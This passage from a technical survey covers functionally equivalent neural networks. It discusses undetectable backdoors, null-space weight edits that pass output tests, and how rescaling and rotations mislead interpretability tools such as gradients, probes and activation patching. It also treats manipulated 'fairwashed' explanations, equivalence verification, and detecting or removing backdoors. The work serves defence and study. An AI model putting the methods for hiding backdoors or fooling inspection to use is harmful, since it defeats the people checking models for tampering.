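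Bogdanov and colleagues place three conditions on the network and its inputs. The first layer must be a fixed matrix of random Gaussian numbers that compresses n inputs to a much smaller number m. The later layers must neither shrink nor stretch distances by more than certain factors. The inputs must be integers within a limited range, such as pixel values. The second condition excludes ordinary ReLUs, because they erase the differences between negative numbers. It also excludes later layers that narrow the representation, which most classifiers have.

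Bogdanov and colleagues measure undetectability by the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks, which is the largest advantage any test can have, even with unlimited computing power. They prove that this distance is at most about √(m/n) when n inputs are compressed to m, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For a million inputs compressed to 100, √(m/n) is 0.01. The result covers more powerful testers than the one by Goldwasser and colleagues, but the advantage need not be negligible in the sense they use. A simple test achieves an advantage of about the same order by summing the squares of the first-layer weights, which add up to slightly less, on average, in a backdoored network.

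We can also infer little about small networks from the limit. Bogdanov and colleagues used n = 784 and m = 256 in a demonstration on images of clothing, which makes √(m/n) 0.57. They did not calculate the actual distance for that network.

The holder of their backdoor knows a secret vector z, with every entry 1 or −1, such that the inputs x and x + z give almost the same output for every x. The backdoor maps distant inputs to unusually close outputs, whereas the usual backdoor maps close inputs to very different outputs. The holder could use it to make a system treat two different items as a match, but not to choose an arbitrary output.

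Honest networks of this type also contain such pairs, but nobody knows where they are. The main difference is that the trainer of a backdoored network knows a pair in advance, which helps explain why the weights reveal so little. The lattice assumption is used only to show that nobody else can feasibly find pairs whose outputs are nearly as close.

A backdoor can be hidden without giving its holder a special power. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the cosine networks of Goldwasser and colleagues, someone without the secret can efficiently find adversarial inputs at least as strong as those the backdoor provides. Using the backdoor can also leak the secret, because the holder activates it by adding the same vector to any input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the vector by subtraction.

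None of these white-box theorems covers a language model whose layers have all been trained. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) proposes a backdoor for modern trained networks, but only conjectures that inspecting the weights would not reveal it. Trained weights follow an unknown distribution, so the earlier proofs do not apply. The paper argues that training already leaves strong irregularities in the weights, and that these would cause any detector to raise many false alarms.

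### Passing output tests without hiding in the weights

A change that no feasible output test can detect can still be obvious in the weights. The results of Tyukin and colleagues concern only outputs on a validation set, so they do not show that a tester who examined the weights would miss the unit responsible. That unit's inactivity on the whole validation set might seem suspicious, but healthy networks also contain many units that contribute little. In one 128-unit layer of the CIFAR-10 network, Tyukin and colleagues found 85 units that could each be removed alone without affecting performance on the validation set.

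A tester with a trusted copy of the original weights could detect a change by comparing them with the network's current weights, even if no output test detected it. The white-box theorems cover a harder case, where the attacker tampers with the network before training begins, so no clean copy exists. The tester can then only check whether the network looks like a typical product of honest training.

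Without restrictions on the backdoor, no detector can answer that question reliably. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli et al., 2024) considers attackers who replace part of the training data. The detector has the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly, which is more than a tester with only the weights would have. If there are infinitely many possible training examples, every detector does no better than random guessing on some combination of clean data and backdoor.

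If the number of possible examples is finite, reliably detecting a backdoor requires a training set that grows at least roughly with the square root of that number. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 grey levels, so the training set would need more than 10⁹⁰⁰ images. This limit applies only if clean and backdoored data can overlap to some extent.

The theorem concerns detectors that must work against every possible backdoor. Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors for particular kinds of backdoor can succeed, and that some published ones do. However, they found that almost all published defences had been tested only on backdoored networks, so the tests don't show how often those defences would wrongly flag a clean network.

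## How each kind of change affects interpretability methods

Interpretability researchers use a network's weights and activations to study how it computes its outputs, but access to these doesn't remove the ambiguity between equivalent networks. An exact symmetry changes many of the quantities that researchers measure inside a network without changing its function. When two networks are equivalent only on the data, some measurements also depend on weights that don't affect the outputs on that data.

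### Units, weights and similarities

The hidden units in 3·ReLU(2x − 1) and 0.75·ReLU(8x − 4) switch on for the same inputs and make the same contribution to the output. But at x = 2, the activation is 3 in the first version and 12 in the second, and the squares of the three weights add up to 14 in the first and about 81 in the second. So a large activation or large weights don't show that a unit matters much.

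The other symmetries also change some quantities and preserve others:

| Symmetry | Changes | Stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling a ReLU unit | size of its activation, weights and weight gradients | when it is on; each weight times its gradient |
| Change of basis in an attention head | queries, keys and values | attention weights; the products W_KᵀW_Q and W_OW_V |
| Rotation of the residual stream | every coordinate of the stream | lengths of stream vectors and angles between them |

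With RoPE, the product W_KᵀRₙW_Q stays fixed at every distance n. A rotation Q of the stream turns W_KᵀW_Q into Q(W_KᵀW_Q)Qᵀ, which has different entries but the same singular values. The function alone therefore doesn't determine a meaning for any single coordinate of the stream, whereas a hidden ReLU unit remains the same unit apart from its scale and its position in the layer.

Researchers also compare networks with each other, or with brains, by checking which inputs they represent in similar ways. A common method takes the dot product of the hidden activations for every pair of inputs and arranges the results in a similarity matrix. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, ReLU(x), and the inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2. The only two inputs with a nonzero similarity are 1 and 2, and their similarity is 2. Adding the unit ReLU(−10x) with an outgoing weight of zero doesn't change the function,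 but it gives −2 and −1 a similarity of 200, which makes them by far the most similar pair.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues studied this freedom in networks with one hidden layer in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026). They considered both the usual symmetries and exact equivalences that add or split units, and proved that all of these act on the hidden activations by adding, duplicating or scaling features. In ReLU networks, the range of possible correlations with a fixed reference matrix grows with width until it reaches limits that don't depend on the function.

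Suppose a network has at least as many input coordinates as there are test inputs, and the inputs are in general position. Then, for any reference similarity matrix, there is an equivalent network whose own similarity matrix has a correlation close to 1 with the reference, and another whose correlation is close to −1. For ten test inputs, these networks need at most 44 more hidden units than the smallest equivalent network. A high correlation between a network's similarity matrix and one from brain recordings is therefore weak evidence that the network and the brain compute the same thing.

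Theiss and colleagues also found that choosing the equivalent network with the smallest weights removes much of the ambiguity. Multiplying the incoming weight and constant term of 3·ReLU(2x − 1) by c, and dividing the outgoing weight by c, gives a sum of squares of 5c² + 9/c², which is smallest, at about 13.4, when c is about 1.16. Units that contribute nothing get zero weights. Under some conditions on the remaining units, all the smallest-norm versions have the same similarity matrix at every sufficient width, and each unit's weight in that matrix reflects its contribution to the function. A trained network may not be at this minimum, so one would have to transform it before comparing.

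### Gradients with respect to weights

Many tools rank parts of a network by the gradient of the loss with respect to their weights, on the assumption that parts with larger gradients are more important. In the rescaling tests described earlier, Kim also compared these rankings, and the decisions based on them, between equivalent versions of a network.

In the median of the 66 tests on text classifiers, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients was still in the top three after rescaling. When Kim removed the top three heads of a layer, the two versions differed in accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. Rescaling also affected a method for private training that shrinks an example's gradient if it exceeds a threshold. In the median test, rescaling changed whether the method shrank the gradient for 20.8 per cent of examples.

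In 324 further tests on a small classifier, the two sets of top three heads overlapped by an average of 79 per cent with mild rescaling but only 51 per cent with strong rescaling. The eight public models that Kim checked were already nearly balanced and needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to equalise the sizes of their paired matrices. Imbalances in ordinary models may therefore affect results less than the strongest tests suggest, but engineers also rescale weights deliberately before compressing a model.

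Kim proved that rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads, provided both matrices in every pair have nonzero gradients. If the squared sizes of the two gradients are a and b, rescaling by a factor c changes the head's squared score from a + b to ac² + b/c². The new score has a minimum but no maximum. Suppose a = b = 1 for one head and a = b = 4 for another. Their squared scores are 2 and 8, so the second head ranks higher. Rescaling only the first head with c = 3 raises its squared score to about 9.1, which puts it above the second.

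Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives a product that simple rescaling doesn't change. For both 3·ReLU(2x − 1) and 0.75·ReLU(8x − 4), the products at x = 2 are 9 for the outgoing weight, 12 for the incoming weight and −3 for the constant term. A score built from such products gave the same top three heads in all 66 tests, as did removing each head and measuring the effect on the output, which doesn't involve weight gradients.

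A general change of basis mixes weights instead of only rescaling them, so it can change these products. For this case, Kim derived a score from the gradient with respect to the product of the two matrices. The score stays the same under any invertible change of basis, but it measures the importance of the whole product and can't rank the individual directions inside it.

Exactly equivalent networks have the same gradients with respect to the input. Their outputs match at x and at every point near it, so their derivatives at x must match too.

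### What equal outputs imply for probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to detect a property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful. Lee and Kondor studied how probes on one language model relate to probes on another with the same outputs in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026). Their theorem concerns the final hidden vector, which the last matrix turns into logits.

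Let h(x) and h′(x) be the final vectors of two models for input x, and let U and U′ be their last matrices. Suppose that Uh(x) = U′h′(x) for every input x in some set. The theorem has these conditions:

- both final vectors have the same number of entries, d;
- the vectors h(x) for the inputs in the set span all d dimensions;
- U and U′ both have rank d.

There is then exactly one invertible matrix B such that h′(x) = Bh(x) for every x in the set, and U′ = UB⁻¹. U′ has rank d, so it has a left inverse L, with LU′ = I. Multiplying the logit equation U′h′(x) = Uh(x) on the left by L gives h′(x) = LUh(x), so B = LU.

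If the models agree only on next-token probabilities, the last matrices may also differ by one vector added to every row. If the models have output biases, the final vectors may also differ by a constant shift. Lee and Kondor also proved an approximate version, in which small differences in the logits imply a nearly linear relation. The size of the error depends on how well the last matrix separates different final vectors.

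The spanning condition can fail in practice. For example, LayerNorm without learned biases confines its output to d − 1 dimensions. The theorem also doesn't cover earlier layers, where models with equal outputs can represent the input in very different ways.

For any linear probe p on the first model, the probe B⁻ᵀp on the second gives the same score to every input in the set, since (B⁻ᵀp)·h′(x) = p·h(x). Restrictions on the probe can break this match. Suppose that h′ = (h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂) and the property is the value of h₁. A probe limited to one coordinate can read the property in the first model but not in the second, where it needs both. Penalising large probe weights can also break the match, because B may stretch some directions and shrink others.

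Lee and Kondor proved that, among probe families made up of continuous functions with a finite number of free coefficients, only the polynomials up to a fixed degree avoid this dependence, starting with constants and linear probes. Sparse polynomials are not stable, since the single term h₁h₂ in the example becomes (h′₁² − h′₂²)/4, which has two terms. Polynomials built from a limited number of products of linear functions are stable under linear changes of basis, and they can detect more than linear probes. On a task involving agreement between tokens, one such product improved a standard detection score by 17 to 20 points over linear probes in Pythia models.

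The theorem requires equal logits only on the chosen set of inputs, so it also covers equivalence on the data. But then B connects the two models only on those inputs. Wherever their logits differ, h′ must differ from Bh, since U′Bh always equals the first model's logits. A probe carried over from one model to the other may therefore work on every ordinary input and fail on a trigger.

### Manipulated explanations

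Classifier decisions are also commonly explained with input gradients, which show how much a small change in each input feature, such as a pixel, would change the output. Exact equivalence preserves these gradients, but *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) showed that two classifiers can agree on all the data and still have almost completely different gradients.

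Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men and −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The weights, which are also the gradient of the score, show that the bank discriminates against women. The bank then adds taxes paid as a third feature. Taxes are always 40 per cent of income, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add any multiple of it without changing anyone's score. Adding 1,000 times it changes the weights from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000). The gradient now suggests that the score depends almost entirely on money.

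For a woman with an income of 1 and taxes of 0.4, both versions give a score of −0.8. If her taxes were 0.39, the first version would still give −0.8, but the second would give 9.2. The manipulation is a null-space edit to the input features.

Anders and colleagues' general theorem assumes that the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, inside a D-dimensional input space. Classifiers that agree on this surface share the d components of the gradient along it at each point. The other D − d components describe how the output changes when the input leaves the surface, and one can choose them freely. Anders and colleagues proved that for any classifier and any desired explanation, some other classifier has the same outputs on the whole surface and a gradient whose mean squared difference from the desired one is at most d/D, after rescaling so that no component is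 off by more than 1. If images of 784 pixels varied in only 20 dimensions, the difference would be at most 0.026.

The theorem shows that such a function exists, but not that a network of a given size can compute it. To find one in practice, Anders and colleagues trained copies of image classifiers with a behavioural loss, which kept their outputs close to the originals', and a second term that pushed their gradients towards the shape of the number 42. On test images of digits, clothing and everyday objects, the explanations closely resembled the target, with a structural similarity of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. The mean squared difference between the output probabilities was about 0.001 and accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent, so the copies were only approximately equivalent to the originals on the data.

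To fix this, Anders and colleagues propose removing the components of the explanation that point away from the data surface. In the loan example, both versions of the weights then become about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and the discrimination is visible again. Attempts to manipulate these projected explanations directly were much less successful.

The method requires estimating the directions along the surface at each point. For digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat plane to an image's nearest neighbours in the training set. The CIFAR-10 photographs were too far apart for this, so the researchers trained another network to model the surface, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. A projected explanation also doesn't show how the model behaves outside the surface, so it can't reveal that the manipulated loan score would jump if an applicant's taxes were slightly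 lower.

### Dormant directions in activation patching

Gradients describe how the output responds to small changes in the input. Activation patching makes larger changes inside the network to find out which parts cause an output. A researcher runs the network on one input, stores an activation, and inserts it while running the network on a second input. If the output changes to the one for the first input, the patched part probably carries the relevant information.

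One can also patch a single direction. For a unit vector v, the activation h_B of the second input becomes h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v, which has the same component along v as the activation h_A of the first input and is otherwise unchanged. The result may be an activation that no ordinary input produces. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed how this can mislead researchers in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*.

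Activation patching can seem to find a variable along a direction that the network does not use to compute its output. Suppose a network's hidden activation for input x is (x, 0, x) and its outgoing weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is always x. Only the third number carries information about the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has an outgoing weight of 0, so it is causally disconnected. The second could change the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. The direction therefore seems to represent the input, although the patch left the third number at 1. The patch used the difference between the inputs in the disconnected number to set the dormant number to 2, which changed the output.

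Patching either of these two numbers alone would have no effect. The result of the patch also depends on the second outgoing weight. If that weight were 7 instead of 2, the unpatched network would still output x for every x, but the same patch would give 15. The same patch can therefore produce different outputs in networks that are exactly equivalent.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using a task about names. After "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use it to copy the other name. The hidden units of layer 8 lie between these two groups of heads but seem to play little part in the task.

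The researchers used gradient descent to find the direction in these hidden units whose patching did most to make the model prefer the wrong name. They did the same for the residual stream after layer 8, which carries all the information from earlier layers to the later heads at that token. They then removed the part of each direction that the next matrices ignore, meaning the part in the null space of those weight matrices:

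| What they patched | Reduction in the correct name's lead | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the hidden units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

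The lead is the difference between the two names' logits. Removing the ignored part eliminated most of the effect for the hidden units, but the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect. Patching all the hidden units slightly strengthened the correct answer. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the hidden-unit block's weights with random ones, so the effect of a direction in those units is probably weak evidence of what they had learned.

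A second experiment, on factual recall, gave a clearer result. For 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL knew, patching one direction in the hidden units could often change the model's answer from one fact to the other. Removing the ignored part of that direction eliminated the effect, and patching all the hidden units had almost no effect.

Each of these patches corresponds to a simple edit of the weight matrix that produces the same output at the patched token. This may explain why knowledge-editing methods can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. The edit can activate a dormant path instead of altering a stored fact.

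Makelov and colleagues expect such paths to be common. Each block of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a residual stream of 768 entries, so its output matrix maps at least 2,304 independent directions to zero. Activations along some of these directions are likely to vary with any given feature of the input. The same matrix can usually write in any direction of the stream, including those that later layers use. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where information can't bypass the patch, and checking each direction's role by other means.

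### Whether the effect is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the linear algebra but reject the word "illusion". Atticus Geiger also co-wrote the paper they are replying to. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next matrix ignores, so a useful direction will often have a component in those ignored directions. They therefore consider finding such a direction a discovery about how the network represents information.

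Wu and colleagues also argue that the test with the ignored part removed can reject good directions. In the three-number network, everyone agrees that the third number, (0, 0, 1), carries the information. The outgoing weights ignore part of this direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and respond to the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). According to the reply, patching from 5 into 1 along the remainder raises the output to only 1.8 instead of 5.

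This figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If the remainder is first rescaled to length 1, as the definition of a patch requires, the activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the good direction passes. But the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also passes, because removing its ignored part leaves the same remainder. So the test can't separate the two directions in this small network, which supports the reply's broader point that the test isn't reliable by itself.

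The reply's other main objection is that the evidence is weak. The best direction in the hidden units reversed only 4.2 per cent of preferences, although GPT-2 solves the task 91.6 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the experiment failed to find any relevant structure, and they report values of around 85 per cent in their own work on another model. The objection is weaker against the experiment on facts, where patches often did change the answer.

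The longer 2023 version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* defends the word "illusion" by arguing that the effect vanishes when one patches only the causally relevant part. Much of the disagreement is about what a successful patch should establish. It shows that a change along the direction can steer the network, but not that the network uses that direction on ordinary inputs. The experiments with random weights and whole-block patches are better evidence about whether it does.

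### The Interaction Basis

Some researchers have tried to build a description of a network that ignores its redundant weights from the start. Bushnaq and colleagues proposed one that they call the Interaction Basis. It replaces the coordinates of each layer's activations with new ones in two steps:

1. Calculate the matrix G of the recorded activations, remove the directions in which they don't vary from zero, and rescale the others so that all have the same average size.
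2. Calculate how strongly the network's final output responds to each remaining direction. Rotate the coordinates to line up with the strongest responses, remove directions with no response, and scale the rest by their effect.

Multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and the next weights by its inverse leaves the method's final coordinates unchanged except possibly for their signs, unless two directions have equally strong effects. The method therefore ignores changes of basis, and it also ignores directions missing from the activations or gradients. Its derivation assumes that activations and gradients are roughly independent and that layers can be treated separately.

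In the earlier example, the recorded activations were (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the row (2, −1, 0) gave the outputs 2 and −1. If this row produces the network's final output, the Interaction Basis has a single coordinate, with the values 2 and −1 on the two inputs. The first step removes the unused direction (1, 1, −1), and the second removes a direction along which the activations vary without affecting the output.

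The edited row (12, 9, −10) gives the same coordinate as the original, because the two differ only along the removed direction. On the activation (1, 1, 0), the original row outputs 1 and the edited one outputs 21, but the coordinate is 1/3 for both. If a backdoor's trigger produced that activation, the description would omit the backdoor. A practical version must also remove directions with very little variation, so it could lose a response to rare inputs even if some of them were in the dataset.

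Whether this is a fault depends on the researcher's purpose. A researcher explaining how a network handles a particular dataset has good reason to leave out weights the network doesn't use on that dataset. But the removed directions may matter for claims about other inputs.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a variant that takes less computation and measures each direction's effect on the next layer instead of the final output. In a small transformer that does modular addition and a CIFAR-10 image classifier, the new coordinates isolated more of the features used in the computation than principal component analysis, which orders directions only by how much the activations vary along them. In the image classifier, the new coordinates also gave fewer important connections between features in neighbouring layers.

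The method brought no substantial improvement on two language models, GPT-2 Small and a model with about a million weights trained on children's stories. The connections remained dense and the features were no easier to interpret, possibly because the method allows at most as many features as a layer has dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that language models may store more features than dimensions by letting them overlap, with only a few active at a time. In that case, no change of basis could give each feature its own coordinate.

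## Checking which kind of change has been made

Suppose an engineer has a trusted copy of a network's weights and a newer version that gives the same outputs on every test. The newer version may be a renumbered or rescaled copy, or it may contain an edit that changes the output on some untested input. With both files, the engineer can compare the weights as well as the outputs.

### Matching the weights by a known symmetry

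The simplest proof that two networks are exactly equivalent is a symmetry that turns one set of weights into the other. An engineer can find a candidate symmetry by any method, then check it by applying it to the first set of weights and comparing the result with the second.

In a ReLU network, we can first remove the freedom to rescale by putting every unit into a standard form. If we require the incoming weight to be 1, both 3·ReLU(2x − 1) and 0.75·ReLU(8x − 4) become 6·ReLU(x − 0.5). With several inputs, we can instead require the incoming weights to have length 1. The units of the two networks may still be in a different order. Since the network's inputs have a fixed order, we can match the first-layer units by their incoming weights. This fixes the order of the second layer's inputs, so we can continue layer by layer.

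Units can also be paired by their activations. A common procedure, described in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is to run the same data through both networks and choose the renumbering that minimises the total squared difference between their activations. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing without trying all m! orderings. But matching activations do not prove equivalence. In the earlier example, the units with rows (1, 1, −2) and (3, 1, −4) are both off on all the recorded data, so they match perfectly, yet they output 2 and 4 on (1, 1, 0). The engineer still has to check that the weights agree after renumbering.

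A compiler by Kozyra and Bronstein uses a model's code, but not its weights, to work out which reorderings of its coordinates are allowed. Each operation restricts these reorderings. Adding two vectors, for example, requires both to keep the same order. In GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.56 billion weights, the compiler finds 2,449 sets of coordinates that one can reorder independently. Kozyra and Bronstein prove that every reordering the compiler permits preserves the model's function.

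Transformers also allow rotations of the residual stream. In a model with RMSNorm, the engineer first merges the learned scales into the neighbouring matrices. If the newer file is a rotated copy, a single matrix Q maps every token's old initial vector to its new one. For a stream of 4,096 entries, 4,096 tokens with linearly independent vectors determine Q, and vocabularies are usually much larger. The engineer can then undo the rotation and check all the other matrices.

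For attention heads, one can compare the products W_KᵀW_Q and W_OW_V, which stay the same under any change of basis inside a head. With RoPE, W_KᵀRₙW_Q must match at every distance n. Two comparisons for each plane that RoPE rotates are enough to check this, because a rotation by any angle is the cosine of the angle times the identity plus the sine times a quarter turn. If the products match for the identity and the quarter turn, they match at every distance.

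When the heads may also have been reordered, Bento suggests giving each head a signature that includes the eigenvalues of its query–key product and the singular values of its value–output product. Rotating the stream does not change these values, so they can help narrow down which heads in the two networks correspond. Heads that compute different things can share a signature, so the full products still need to be compared.

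If all the weights match, the networks are exactly equivalent up to rounding. Differences too large to come from rounding need further investigation even if they look small, because a large activation can magnify them.

Failing to match two networks' parameters doesn't prove that the networks compute different functions. Bento points out that the query–key product can change without affecting attention, when the change adds the same number to all of a token's scores. Kozyra and Bronstein likewise note that transformations outside their compiler's list may preserve the function. For small ReLU networks, the identifiability results described earlier can sometimes be used to prove from a failed match that the functions differ, but it is usually simpler to look for one input on which the outputs differ.

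### Proving agreement over a region of inputs

Formal verification can prove that two networks agree throughout a stated region of inputs, even if no known symmetry relates them. One approach expresses both networks as a set of constraints and adds the constraint that their outputs differ by at least ε. If a solver shows that no input in the region satisfies all the constraints, the networks agree to within ε there. Each ReLU can be on or off, so a pair of networks with 300 hidden units each has up to 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations to rule out. Solvers can exclude many combinations at once, but not always enough to complete the proof.

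*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that finding such a difference between two ReLU networks is NP-complete, which makes proving its absence coNP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proves the same for agreement on the top-ranked label. A single input is enough to show that two networks disagree, but every known method for proving agreement takes exponential time on some pairs.

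Faster methods calculate bounds on the outputs instead of examining every combination. Bounding each network separately can give very loose results. For x between −1 and 1, the functions 2x and 2.01x have the ranges −2 to 2 and −2.01 to 2.01. From these ranges alone, the outputs could differ by as much as 4.01, although they never differ by more than 0.01. Differential verification avoids this by tracking the difference itself through the layers. If h and h′ are the activations entering a layer in the two networks, the difference after multiplying by the weights is

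Wh − W′h′ = W(h − h′) + (W − W′)h′.

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of this layer's changed weights. If the final bound is too large, the verifier splits the region into smaller pieces and tries again.

Teuber and colleagues built a tool called VeryDiff on this principle. They compared networks with their pruned versions in two settings: aircraft collision avoidance, where each network has five inputs and 300 hidden units, and handwritten digits. The table shows how many test questions VeryDiff and three other verifiers settled:

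| Tool | Collision avoidance: agreement proved | Difference found | Digits: agreement proved | Difference found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |

VeryDiff proved agreement most often, but α,β-CROWN found more differences between the digit networks. Teuber and colleagues suspect this is because α,β-CROWN uses techniques from adversarial attacks to search for differences. An engineer who expects a hidden change should therefore run an adversarial search as well as a proof tool.

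Tracking differences has less of an advantage the more the weights differ. A renumbered copy can have very different weights, so it makes sense to undo any known symmetry first.

Tracking differences also didn't help Teuber and colleagues prove that two networks always choose the same label. They therefore proposed requiring the labels to match only where the original network's confidence is at least δ. A confidence of δ means that the top score leads every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. On networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff proved this property in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18. The guarantee does not rule out label changes where the original network's confidence is below δ.

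Another way to weaken the requirement is to allow exceptions. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) certifies that two networks' outputs differ by at most ε on a given share of a region's volume. The largest network tested, a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, has five hidden layers of 2,048 units and about 23 million weights. Comparing it with a version that had 5 per cent pruned, and setting ε to 0.075, Li, Song and Li certified a region of radius 0.31 without exceptions and 0.37 when the difference could exceed ε on 0.01 per cent of the volume.

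That small share can leave plenty of room for a trigger. Li and colleagues varied 15 pixels in their tests on digits. A box that spans 54 per cent of the region's width in each of those pixels fills less than 0.01 per cent of its volume, so the two networks could disagree everywhere inside the box and still pass.

Proofs about the original network can sometimes speed up the check of a compressed one. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes a method that reuses combinations of ReLU states already shown to be impossible in the original network. Many remained impossible after quantisation, but pruning changed the network's internal behaviour more and made the search require more computation.

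These networks are far smaller than current language models. Many of the certified regions also cover only inputs close to a chosen one, although those for the particle-jet networks are larger. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checks larger models, but for the easier problem of whether two programs that run the same model are equivalent. One program may store a matrix transposed or combine several operations into one. The paper's tool, EMERGE, runs both programs, looks for intermediate values that match, and tries to establish general rules that explain the matches. It established equivalence for correct pairs of programs, detected 10 of 13 known bugs, and found 8 new ones that developers confirmed.

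EMERGE checks some rules with a solver, but can only test others on random inputs because the code behind them is too opaque to analyse. It also uses a default tolerance of 0.01 when comparing values, so it could miss a small edit to the weights. This makes it better suited to finding software bugs than deliberate changes.

Formal methods for whole language models are at an early stage. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar (2026) relate transformers to weighted automata, simpler machines that assign a number to each string. They also give a statistical test of whether two such automata define the same distribution within a tolerance. Even if the test could be run on a large model, it could miss a big change to the answer for one rare prompt, because the tolerance applies to the whole distribution.

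### Following the weight difference outside the data

When neither a symmetry nor a proof settles the matter, the engineer can study what changed. Let Δ = W′ − W be the difference in one layer after undoing any known symmetry, and let Π project onto the space that the recorded activations span. Then

Δ = ΔΠ + Δ(I − Π).

The first part can change the layer's output on the recorded data, while the second is a null-space edit. In the earlier example, where the row (2, −1, 0) became (12, 9, −10), the first part was zero and the second was 10·(1, 1, −1).

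A large second part suggests that the function may have changed, but does not prove it. The network may be unable to produce any activation in those directions, as with the exact edit that LayerNorm allows. Conversely, the second part may be exactly zero even for a harmful edit, because recorded activations usually vary a little in every direction.

A more useful measure is the mean of ‖Δh‖² over the recorded activations, compared with its mean over activations from other kinds of input, such as code, other languages or random tokens. Suppose the data consist of (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and the slightly noisy (1, 0, 1.01). The edit to the row causes a mean squared change of about 0.0033 on the data, but a squared change of 400 on (1, 1, 0), about 120,000 times as much. If earlier layers have changed too, h should come from the newer network, as in the formula for differential verification.

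The engineer can then search for inputs that make Δh large. For images, they can start from an ordinary picture and use gradients to adjust its pixels. For text, they can replace tokens one at a time and keep the replacements that increase ‖Δh‖. In the example, the goal is to find an input for which h₁ + h₂ − h₃ is far from zero. Later layers may cancel the effect, so the engineer then compares the two networks' final outputs. One clear difference proves that the networks are not equivalent. If the search finds nothing, a trigger may still exist, and no feasible search can find the triggers of the cryptographic backdoors described earlier.

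More samples from the original distribution are a poor substitute for this search. If the distribution produces only mixtures of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), no number of samples will reveal the edited row, and the attacks by Tyukin and colleagues often went undetected on an entire validation set. A single input from a different source could reveal the edit if it produces an activation in a new direction.

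### Removing a change without identifying it

An engineer who can't tell whether a change is harmful can try to remove any behaviour that the clean data do not support. Fine-pruning (2018), an early defence, removes the units least active on clean data and then trains the network a little further. This would remove the silent unit with row (1, 1, −2) and an outgoing weight of 1,000. But it would miss the unit with the edited row (12, 9, −10), because that unit is active on one of the two recorded inputs. An attacker can therefore avoid the defence by hiding the change in a unit that ordinary inputs use.

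Another option is to remove the components of the weights that lie outside the observed directions. Applied to the whole weight matrix, this also removes what training had put there, and gives the smallest-norm row from the earlier example. With the earlier weights available, one can project only the difference, replacing W′ with W + ΔΠ:

| Row | Output on (1, 0, 1) | Output on (0, 1, 1) | Output on (1, 1, 0) |
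|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Edited | 2 | −1 | 21 |
| Edited, all weights projected | 2 | −1 | 1/3 |
| Edited, only the difference projected | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Projecting only the difference restores the original row in this case. In general, it keeps the part of an update that affects the observed data and discards the rest, which may include a legitimate correction for a rare input. If the engineer doesn't need the update, going back to the old file is simpler.

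The harm done by projection would hardly show up in clean tests. Suppose (1, 1, 0) is a legitimate activation that occurs once in a million inputs, and the correct output is 1. Projecting all the weights changes the output to 1/3, which adds only about 0.0000004 to the mean squared error over the distribution.

Peng and colleagues use an exact symmetry as part of a method for removing backdoors. They renumber the hidden units of a backdoored network to make a copy whose activations are as different as possible from the original's. The copy still has the backdoor, but averaging the two networks' weights can produce a network that computes a different function. For example, swapping the two units in 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x) and averaging the old and new weights gives incoming weights of zero, so the output is always zero.

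Instead of a straight average, Peng and colleagues train a curve between the two sets of weights on a small number of clean examples:

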